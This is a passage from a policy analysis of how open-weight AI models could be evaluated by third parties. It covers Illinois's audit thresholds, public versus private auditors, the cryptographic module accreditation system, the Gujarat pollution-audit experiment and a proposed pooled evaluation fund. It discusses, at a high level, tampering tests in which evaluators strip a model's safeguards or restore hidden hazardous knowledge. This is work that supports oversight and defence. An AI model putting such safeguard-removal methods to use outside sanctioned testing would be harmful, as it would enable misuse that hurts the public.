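### Open-weight developers below the thresholds

Only the Illinois law makes anyone undergo an audit, so its thresholds decide which open-weight developers are covered at state level. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. With the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, a model that uses N = 40 billion parameters per token would reach it after training on

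D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 420 trillion. If the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the model would use only about 7 per cent of the computation needed to count as a frontier model in Illinois. Even a very large open-weight model could therefore fall well below the threshold.

A model can also become more capable with little computation of its own, for example by training on a stronger model's answers. The Senate's text counts the computation used for the original training and later modifications, but does not expressly count the computation used to train the stronger model.

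The revenue threshold excludes start-ups and most academic and non-profit laboratories. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology group can still be covered. The exclusion sensibly spares small developers an annual audit that could cost them a large part of their budgets. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's income. Low revenue may suggest that a closed model has few users, whereas millions of people can download open weights from a company that earns almost nothing from them.

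A large company that has trained a frontier model exceeds both thresholds and is subject to audits, but the framework and release reports apply only to frontier models. The company can therefore release a smaller open-weight model outside those rules. The audit would then cover how the company manages its largest models, which may all be closed, but not the open-weight model, which the company can't withdraw after release.

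Most people who strip the safeguards from a published model will escape the audit too, because they do not have revenue of $500 million.

Legislators knew they had left some developers out. According to the findings in another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that such models may soon pose this risk through cyberattacks.

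The Senate's text applies to any company that meets the thresholds, including foreign ones. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for use, modification or copying, which fits an open-weight release. But Illinois would have as much trouble enforcing its penalties against a Chinese company as a British regulator would. The two federal proposals also concentrate on large developers and would be similarly hard to enforce abroad, though the federal government has other means of pressure, such as trade restrictions.

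In one respect, SB 315 is stricter about open-weight models than many evaluators are. The Senate's text excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not dismiss a risk because another open-weight model already gives the same help. This would prevent each release in a series from counting as harmless because of the one before.

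### Audits of companies and releases of models

Even a developer that meets every threshold can publish weights before an outsider has examined them. Illinois requires a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. A report published at deployment can still be useful for a closed model, because the developer can restrict access if the findings are worrying, but it comes too late for an open-weight model.

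The audit usually comes months after the release. If an auditor examines a company every January and the company publishes a model's weights in March, the auditor will first look at the release ten months later, and the public may have to wait another 30 days after the company receives the report. If releases fall evenly through the year, the average wait for the next audit is six months in Illinois and would be three months under the federal proposals. More frequent audits would shorten the delay, but the test would still come after the release.

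A company audit can still help before a model's release. An auditor might notice that a framework has no procedure for deciding whether to publish weights, and a company that expects an auditor to read its records may test more carefully. The Great American AI Act would go further by calling for ongoing verification and access to staff. A licensed IVO with that access could learn of a planned open-weight release in time to object, but neither the California committee nor Kalkar and colleagues describe requiring the developer to wait for the IVO's approval.

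Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model that has not been released, but they need not cover what outsiders might do with its weights.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that a new version or a derivative needs a fresh review. If they are right, a satisfactory company audit is weak evidence about the company's next model. But applying the principle strictly would be unworkable for open-weight models, because nobody can review every derivative. A more practical rule would require each materially different version that the developer publishes to undergo the tampering tests that Tse and colleagues recommend.

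Dario Amodei of Anthropic came close to proposing such a rule in a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted qualified third parties to test the models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote that government should be able to have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", though only blocking would work for open-weight models.

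Anthropic's accompanying policy framework is less specific about timing. It would have developers regularly engage an evaluator to examine their models and review their latest risk report, which again ties the evaluation to the company's reporting cycle. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic later suggested to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. That standard could be hard to meet for open-weight models, because the danger from published weights may depend on someone finding a better way to modify them months later. An evaluator could be confident that a model was unsafe to publish and still be unable to call the catastrophe imminent.

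To turn the Illinois audit into a pre-release evaluation, legislators would have to require it before each open-weight release instead of on a fixed schedule. The developer would give an approved evaluator the weights and enough time to test modified versions, and a public authority would receive the results before the developer could publish the weights. The existing definition of "deploy" covers the event that would trigger the duty, but it excludes making a model available primarily for research or evaluation. That exception makes sense for a few vetted testers, but legislators would need to state that it does not cover a public download labelled as a research release.

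## Who tests in other regulated industries

Governments have already had to choose between public and private testers for aircraft, medical devices, radio equipment and company accounts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such arrangements to work out who should test advanced AI. Its answer depends on the kind of test, and part of that answer changes once a model's weights are public.

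### Nine industries and the three steps of an audit

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, began with sectors that the US, the EU and the UK class as critical infrastructure. They kept the sectors with fast innovation, as measured by patents, and chose a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the nine cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

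Every audit can be divided into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For an AI benchmark, this means choosing or writing the questions, running the model on them, and deciding what the scores mean and whether more tests are needed. Different bodies can carry out different steps. Aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the firms.

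To explain such differences, Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, using a rough proxy for each:

- possible harm to outsiders (the UK's National Risk Register)
- uncertainty about the risks (the length of international standards and the share still in draft)
- the cost of verifying a company's claims (how invasive the tests are)
- the sensitivity of the information (government classification rules)
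- market concentration
- how specialised the auditors' skills are (salaries)
- public attention (Google News results)

The table shows the average scores, the researchers' ranking of public involvement, and their staffing figures. The last column is adjusted to an industry the size of American generative AI in 2024.

| What is audited | Average score | Rank for public involvement | Public audit staff | Adjusted staff |
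|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 2 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 4 | n/a | n/a |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 5 | n/a | n/a |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 6 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
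| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | 9 | 30 | Under 30 |

The two orderings are nearly the same, but the scores are too rough to prove much. The researchers call their cut-off points somewhat arbitrary. They rate the potential harm from medical software as high because of an entry in the risk register about accidents with dangerous goods. In their appendix, they score information about radio devices as highly sensitive because of export controls, but in the main text they say those devices are tested privately partly because the information is less sensitive.

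A more basic limit is that the study records who audits but not whether the audits catch faults. It assumes a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. Aviation, for example, ranks second for public involvement but has still had serious certification failures. The study also leaves out what happens after an audit, such as publication and enforcement. Its American focus may matter less, because a brief comparison with the EU and the UK found no major differences.

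### When the government should test

Stein and colleagues turn these patterns into a decision procedure. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is, which depends on possible harm, uncertainty, verification cost and sensitivity. If these are high, independence matters most, and the auditor should be a public body or a private expert appointed by a public authority. If they are low, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access or can build them cheaply. A large number of audits and a standardised test both favour private firms, including firms that the audited company selects. Stein and colleagues reason that such firms can expand quickly but have a motive to be lenient, because they want the company to hire them again.

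For AI, the researchers want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and require full or partial access to a model's inner workings ("white-box" or "grey-box" access). They would leave company governance, most security audits and "black-box" benchmarks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, to private firms. The government would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

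For dangerous capabilities, the procedure gives more weight to who chooses the evaluator for a particular job than to whether the evaluator is accredited, and it does not simply favour government laboratories over private ones. An expert whom the European Commission appoints to examine a model counts as publicly appointed, so the study would allow that expert to do the most critical tests. A California IVO that a developer hires counts as selected by the developer, even though the state has approved it.

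The result also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The study's scores for advanced AI range from 1.7, between credit ratings and power grids, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who expects only modest harm could accept the study's method and still prefer private auditors for nearly everything.

### Hundreds of public staff

If AI remains as critical as the researchers fear and a few companies still dominate the market, they estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of full-time audit staff. They reached this figure partly by comparing agencies. If an agency has F audit staff and its industry has annual revenue of R billion dollars, the adjusted number is

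S = 25F / R,

because they put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024. For aircraft, F is 1,822 and R is 63, so S is about 720.

The inputs are weak. The researchers often had to assume that an agency divides its staff equally among its listed tasks. For nuclear plants, they used about $360 million of cybersecurity spending instead of the industry's revenue, which scaled a team of 36 people up to well over 1,000. The formula would give 2,500 for those inputs, which is above the published range. The researchers also acknowledge that an industry's revenue doesn't necessarily match its demand for audits. Revenue could double because more people use the same few models, even if the number of models to test stays the same.

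As a check, 11 people who work on AI audits at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits were asked how much work each test takes. The resulting estimate is that, when the risks are high, automated benchmarks need one to three people for a week, while expert attacks on the same model need 10 to 100 people for a month. The range is wide because testing for an unfamiliar threat or with a new method can take far longer.

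Both methods suggest that a body which tests models itself needs many more people than one that checks private auditors, though neither gives a number precise enough for a budget. The researchers count eight federal staff who oversee the approval of radio devices. AISI had just over 100 technical staff at the start of 2026, which put it at the bottom of the range they propose for AI. CAISI's budget is far smaller than AISI's. Technical specialists make up at least 70 per cent of the staff who examine aircraft and medical devices, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for radio devices.

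### How public weights change the answer

The study's logic supports government involvement before an open-weight release at least as strongly as it does for a closed model. The evaluator has to keep unreleased weights secret, tampering tests are expensive and may miss the best attack, and nobody can recall a dangerous release. All four measures of criticality are therefore high for a model near the frontier, and the evaluator should be a public body or an organization it appoints.

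But a law that copied the study's division of work unchanged would suit open-weight models badly. Private firms would run the black-box tests, which include refusal tests and cover the model only as its developer released it. Most models might then receive only these tests, while a small government team examined a few in depth. The standard evaluation of an open-weight model has to include modifying it, whoever carries it out.

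Once a model's weights are released, private firms can download them too, so the need for access is no longer a reason for the government to do the testing. The number of models to test also grows as others publish modified versions.

The market for open-weight models may be less concentrated as well. The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl index,

H = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is each company's market share in per cent. It assumes that two AI companies have 25 per cent each and four have 12.5 per cent each, which gives 1,875 and counts as high. Twenty open-weight developers of equal size would give only 20 × 5² = 500, on the border between low and medium. By the study's own reasoning, private laboratories should then do much of the routine testing of published models, even if it involves full access to the weights.

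However, the findings can remain dangerous. Suppose an evaluator discovers which training data restores a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful. If the finding leaks, the provider of a closed model can block the method, but with an open-weight model, anyone who reads the finding can download the weights and follow the instructions. The evaluator also has a working modified copy. Tampering tests in biology and chemistry should therefore stay with public bodies or security-cleared appointees even after the model's release. The case is less clear for cyber tests, because a score reveals much less than a working attack, and several private firms published scores for GLM-5.2.

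Stein and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs one change. White-box access is a good reason for public involvement before a model is released, but after release, who tests should depend on how sensitive the subject is.

Private evaluators can also use open models to become good enough for more sensitive work. The study recommends that they develop their methods on open models and then apply them to closed ones. For example, an evaluator can practise tampering tests before any developer trusts it with unreleased weights.

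### Cryptographic modules in the United States and Canada

One system outside the nine cases divides the testing of cryptographic modules between private laboratories and government. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data inside products such as phones, routers and disk drives. NIST, which also houses CAISI, and Canada's Communications Security Establishment founded the system in July 1995, according to NIST's *Application Package and Information*. Both governments still run it.

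American federal agencies that use encryption must use validated modules, and they treat data protected by any other module as unencrypted. Companies that want to sell to the government therefore have a strong reason to get their modules validated, although no law stops them from selling unvalidated modules to other customers. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 5,000 modules validated so far, of which over 1,000 are active.

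The requirements come from FIPS 140-3, a federal standard based on international ones. A company chooses and hires an accredited laboratory, which examines the module's documents and source code and tests it against the requirements. If the module fails, the company fixes it and the laboratory retests it. The laboratory then sends a report to the government reviewers, who can ask questions or demand more tests before issuing a certificate. A certificate normally lasts five years. In terms of the three audit steps, governments and standards bodies develop the test, a private laboratory collects the evidence, and government judges it.

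The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* bars a laboratory from testing a module if the laboratory designed or coded any part of it, wrote original design documents for it or has a financial interest in it. A testing laboratory may explain the requirements to the company and reorganise existing documents into the required format. The company still chooses its laboratory, but the government reviews every report, so a lenient laboratory is less useful to the company.

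### How a laboratory gets and keeps its accreditation

NIST's laboratory accreditation programme makes the final decision on each applicant, on the advice of the team that validates modules. The applicant has a year to complete the following steps:

1. It applies, pays the fees and submits a description of how it manages its work. NIST picks assessors who have no conflict of interest with the laboratory.
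2. The assessors check its management system against NIST's handbooks.
3. At least two of its testers pass an exam of about 100 questions on subjects such as physical security, algorithms and the handling of encryption keys.
4. The assessors inspect the laboratory, usually for two or three days.
5. The laboratory tests a sample module supplied by the assessors and submits a report, so that they can see whether it finds what it should. The manual allows this before or after the inspection, while NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP*, updated four months later, requires it before.

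An accredited laboratory must renew its accreditation every year and keep at least two certified testers. Inspectors return after the first year and then every two years, and can also visit unannounced. From its second year, the laboratory must submit at least two test reports a year, partly so that the government can keep checking its competence.

Reviewers can give a laboratory penalty points for poor work: one for a basic process error, two or three for a significant quality problem, four for mishandling sensitive information, and five for submitting a module with a security flaw. They recommend suspending a laboratory that accumulates 12 points in two years, for example through two missed security flaws and one significant quality problem.

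### Delays in government review

In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (October 2025), Lawlor counted 23 laboratories worldwide and estimated that the government programme had about 15 people. Lawlor, who works for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, said that testing took two to four months, but that a typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year because of the queue for government review. On 24 September 2025, 236 cryptographic modules were in that process.

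An Amazon module spent 377 days in the FIPS 140 process, including 329 waiting for review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel module tracked by sec-certs waited 250 of its 341 days. In both cases the private laboratories had already finished their first round of tests, so more laboratories would only have lengthened the queue for review.

The programme tried to shorten the queue in 2024 by offering interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. They give less assurance because the government reviews the reports less rigorously, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains. The reviewers also planned to spend less time answering questions about how to apply the rules, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

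NIST said that the interim certificates had greatly sped up its work, and atsec, a testing laboratory, said the queue was much improved. But Lawlor wrote a year later that the certificates had not significantly shortened the wait, and counted only seven validations in August and September 2025. The measure may have let the programme clear old reports but left it with too few staff to keep up with new ones.

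Later reforms included focused reviews of simpler software modules and a quick initial check that returns poor reports to the laboratory. NIST is also developing a system for laboratories to submit test evidence in a standard format that software can check. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration of this system, so the system probably does not explain much of the recent progress.

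The queue had shrunk considerably by 30 November 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) still included 181 modules, 23 per cent fewer than in September 2025, but only 13 of those shown were waiting for a reviewer to start. Nine of the 13 had reached that stage in the previous five weeks, and the other four, all from SK hynix companies, had been there since 2025. The comparison is approximate because NIST changed its categories and now separately counts reports that need correction after the initial check (NIST, *Modules In Process*).

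### What would work for open-weight models

The cryptographic system depends on detailed requirements that a module either meets or fails. Lawlor warns companies that they must conform fully. Open-weight evaluation has no comparable standard for the most important question, which is how much harm a capable attacker could do with a modified model. If a laboratory finds no dangerous capability, a government reviewer who reads only the report may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or the laboratory stopped testing too early.

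A validated encryption module protects the agency that buys it, so the agency has good reason to look for a certificate. Testing an open-weight model is meant mainly to protect other people from those who misuse it, and the misusers will not care whether the model is certified. Federal purchasing rules would therefore work less well for models than for encryption, and evaluation would have to be a condition of publication.

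Modified versions are another difficulty. Under the manual, a modified cryptographic module loses its validation unless it undergoes a new validation or a revalidation. The same rule would remove approval from almost all derivatives of open-weight models but wouldn't stop anyone from using them.

A year's wait would also be unworkable for AI. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models on AISI's cyber tests, so an impressive model could become ordinary while its report waited for review. If a law forbade publication until the government finished its review, developers would press for weaker tests or publish elsewhere. If the law allowed publication after a fixed period, a backlog would let untested models through. An accreditation law therefore has to fund government reviewers as well as approve private laboratories. AI reviewers would probably also get more questions about the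 rules than cryptography reviewers do, because the tests are less settled.

The system's rules against testing one's own work would transfer well because they do not depend on the technology. An accrediting body could also replace the sample module with a sample model. It could train a small open-weight model on a harmless but obscure subject, add safeguards that hide this knowledge, and ask each applicant to recover it. An applicant that only checked whether the model refuses requests would fail. Passing would show that an applicant's staff can carry out a basic tampering test, which a written application cannot show, but not that they could find every danger in a very large model.

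Penalty points could work for AI too, and might be easier to apply to open-weight models than to closed ones. After release, other laboratories can repeat the tests, and the accrediting body can penalise an evaluator that missed something it should have found. This would come too late for that model but could keep a careless evaluator away from the next one. The penalties for poor security would have to be harsher than in cryptography, because leaking unreleased weights would amount to publishing the model. In cryptography, mishandling sensitive information adds only a third of the points needed for suspension.

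Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical devices and several other fields, public bodies learned from their access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards and gradually passed more of the auditing to private firms. Most open-weight testing is still at the beginning of that process, which supports the British government's view that accrediting AI assurance firms in 2025 would have been premature. Accreditation could start with tasks on which two competent laboratories should get similar results, such as removing a model's refusals by a published method and scoring the modified model on a fixed set of secret questions. Searching for new and stronger attacks is much harder to standardise, so for now public bodies and the experts they appoint are better suited to it.

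## Evaluators paid by the firms they examine

A company that wants its encryption module validated chooses and pays its own laboratory, and a developer that hired an IVO under California's law would do the same. A randomised experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on how much this arrangement makes auditors lenient and whether another works better.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

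Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants had to be audited every year. Each plant hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

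On paper, the system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator certified the auditors, required each four-person team to have relevant degrees, and recertified the teams every two years. An audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

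### The experiment and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
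3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on its accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading aₚ for each pollutant p with the back-check reading bₚ:

Δₚ = (aₚ − bₚ) / σₚ,

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the differences for water and for air, then averaged those two figures. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

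The researchers also had the colleges take readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke and that 73 per cent were just below it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform reduced false readings of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the reformed plants, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

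The reformed plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Its standard error is 0.10, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected a severe penalty. California's SB 813 sets no penalty for a bad finding, so even an honest evaluator might have little effect on a developer there.

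Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study, the new rules included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reform group received all the changes. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

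They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even at a fixed fee. If nobody rechecked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the plant.

Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed plants even before the accuracy bonus was introduced, so the other three changes together must have had some effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. But the researchers had also shown auditors how the formula applied to their first-year readings, so this feedback may have contributed to the rise along with the money. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because late in the experiment, auditing firms that had recently had one also became more accurate at plants under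 the old system.

Legislators therefore can't adopt only the easiest part of the reform and expect the same result. Illinois, for example, forbids audit fees that depend on the outcome but lets the developer choose the auditor. If the state only routed the payment through a central fund, auditors would still have a reason to please the developers who choose them.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that back-checkers might collude with auditors after the study's two years. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would suit AI audits of a whole company, but they matter less for tests of a model's weights.

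Back-checks would be harder to interpret for AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but a more skilled team may extract more of a model's dangerous knowledge. If the second team gets further than the first, the first has missed something, but the first team's result can still be correct if the second gets less far. An accuracy bonus for AI evaluators should therefore penalise missed capabilities rather than treat the second result as the true one, as the Gujarat formula did. To discourage exaggeration, evaluators could be required to hand over the modified model or the test transcripts behind each finding.

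### Boeing's 737 MAX

A public authority with full power over evaluators still needs the expertise to judge their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it delegates part of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, the FAA authorised company employees to approve aircraft designs on its behalf.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents.

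*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the audit's recommendations. Almost two years after the second crash, the FAA still had limited engineering resources and did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approved designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

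A report by Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee went further, blaming Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also cited "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing employees acted for the FAA, and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Inspector General's separate audit supports the report's criticism of the FAA.

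More expertise might not have prevented the crashes, because skilled engineers can also miss what a company hides. But a regulator that doesn't understand a safety assessment is unlikely to notice what is missing from it. The FAA lacked that understanding despite having far more audit staff than AISI or CAISI, so a large staff does not guarantee it.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. After the Inspector General's audit, Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2021), said he would push the FAA to implement the Act without delay.

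An accredited AI evaluator would have a weaker conflict of interest than Boeing's employees did, because it would not be part of the developer. But a government that licensed evaluators and only read their reports could become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing. To avoid this, it would need some staff of its own who regularly remove models' safeguards and retrain the models. The FAA also had difficulty with new technology in existing aircraft, and the EU's Code of Practice could create a similar problem because it lets a developer skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

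### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. They point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. The government had designated these agencies, but banks still shopped around, because they could go to another agency if one refused a top rating.

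The fund would need a law requiring companies to pay in advance. Fees would reflect the expected work, including how much a model had changed and how complex the tests were, with a sliding scale based on firm size. Developers of frontier models would pay first, and businesses that use AI would contribute as the system expanded. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees.

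An oversight body, which need not be part of government, would decide which evaluators qualified as IVOs and for what kind of work. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each evaluation and pay it. Neither developers nor IVOs would help run the administrator.

IVOs would bid for work by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would first check their expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among bids that met the requirements. Developers could object if an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but they could not choose a replacement.

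Choosing evaluators by expertise makes sense for AI, but it gives the administrator discretion that Gujarat's random assignment did not. A government that controlled the administrator could steer work towards friendly evaluators, and the White House's removal of CAISI's director after four days shows this risk is real. Kalkar and colleagues suggest competition or rotation when several IVOs qualify. A lottery among qualified bidders would leave less room for favouritism.

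IVOs would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work. They could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The oversight body would review some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or prompted credible complaints. These reviews resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but reviewers would need to repeat some tests, not just inspect the records, to find capabilities that an evaluator had missed. Poor work would count against an IVO when the administrator made later assignments.

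If a developer fixed a problem the IVO had found, the IVO would retest the model. If the developer disputed the finding on technical grounds, the administrator would appoint one or more IVOs not involved in the original evaluation to review the finding. A protected reserve in the fund would pay for the review, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto it. A separate arbitration authority would make binding decisions on access to information. A developer could not pass by withholding evidence, because the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion.

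This second opinion may not be very independent, because the field is so small that the reviewers are likely to be the first evaluator's friends or competitors. For an open-weight model, the law would also have to bar the developer from releasing the weights until the review ended. Otherwise, the developer could dispute a finding and release them anyway.

Existing levies are only partial precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board supervises auditors, whom companies still hire themselves. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards product reviews by a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, which suggests that a levy could also pay for testing by a government institute. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees for both government institutes and outside auditors.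 Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

### Who would pay for open-weight models

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations because they create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products. But an open-weight developer may earn little from its model. A fee based on the work involved could be too high for a university or a start-up, because a large model costs just as much to test even if its developer gives it away. A sliding scale would solve that problem, but other companies would have to pay the difference.

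A rough calculation suggests that they could afford it. RAND's review covered about 28 open-weight model families a year, and Stein and colleagues estimate that expert attacks on one high-risk model would take 10 to 100 people a full month. If we assume each person costs $20,000 a month, testing all 28 families this thoroughly would cost between $5.6 million and $56 million a year, plus computing power. Many of the models would not need such expensive tests. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation.

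If 28 developers shared a bill of $56 million equally, each would owe $2 million. If the fund charged by revenue, a few large companies would pay nearly all of it, and some of them sell closed models that compete with the free ones. Those sellers could reasonably complain about paying for their competitors' safety tests, and they might also want the tests to be harsh. Kalkar and colleagues' ban on companies helping to run the fund would limit this influence, but the companies could still lobby legislators to cut the levy. A large reserve and fees fixed for several years would make the fund less vulnerable.

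Lawmakers could spread the cost by charging businesses that earn money from open-weight models, such as cloud companies that host them and firms that build products on them. Kalkar and colleagues' plan, in which businesses that use AI contribute, would allow such a charge. The charge would also raise money from the use of foreign models, because a domestic cloud company would have to pay even if the model's developer is abroad. But people who run the weights on their own machines would pay nothing, and a high charge could lead others to do the same.

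Random assignment before release also requires that every evaluator in the pool can protect unreleased weights. A larger pool makes it harder for developers to influence the choice but gives thieves more possible targets. The fund could reduce this risk by providing secure computers for all the evaluators to use. It would probably need to buy computing power anyway, since few outside evaluators could repeat training like OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

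Foreign developers could refuse to pay or to submit their models. Even in Gujarat, where the law allowed the regulator to close plants or cut off their water and electricity, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in each year of the experiment. Some claimed that the rules did not cover them. The reformed system did not lead to a statistically significant increase in filing. A fund would likewise give a Chinese developer no new reason to hand over unreleased weights.

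But once such a developer published its weights, the administrator could assign an evaluator without the developer's money or consent. Kalkar and colleagues' protected reserve could pay for this work if the law allowed its use for models whose developers had not contributed. Domestic companies would then pay to test a foreign competitor's model, but defenders could use the findings to prepare, and businesses could learn of any dangers before building on the model.

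## Three open-weight releases under each arrangement

In 2026, the American developer Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August, China's Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and France's Mistral released Mistral Large 4, also open-weight, in late October. No law required them to wait for an outside test, but they gave outsiders very different opportunities to examine the models before publishing the weights.

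### What outsiders tested before publication

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta evaluated the model against its own safety framework for open-weight models. Meta does not appear to have used an outside tester. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta's board is adopting a structure for defining the company's safety criteria, which would keep those decisions inside Meta.

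Meta trained Glimmer on the answers of a much larger model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had found the risks of a larger closed model in the same line acceptable, but only for release in the Meta AI assistant, and partly because of the assistant's safeguards. Those safeguards don't come with downloaded weights, so the finding doesn't apply to Glimmer. However, an outside test was less urgent for this model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* reports that it scores 6 on a general capability index, half the median for open-weight models of similar size.

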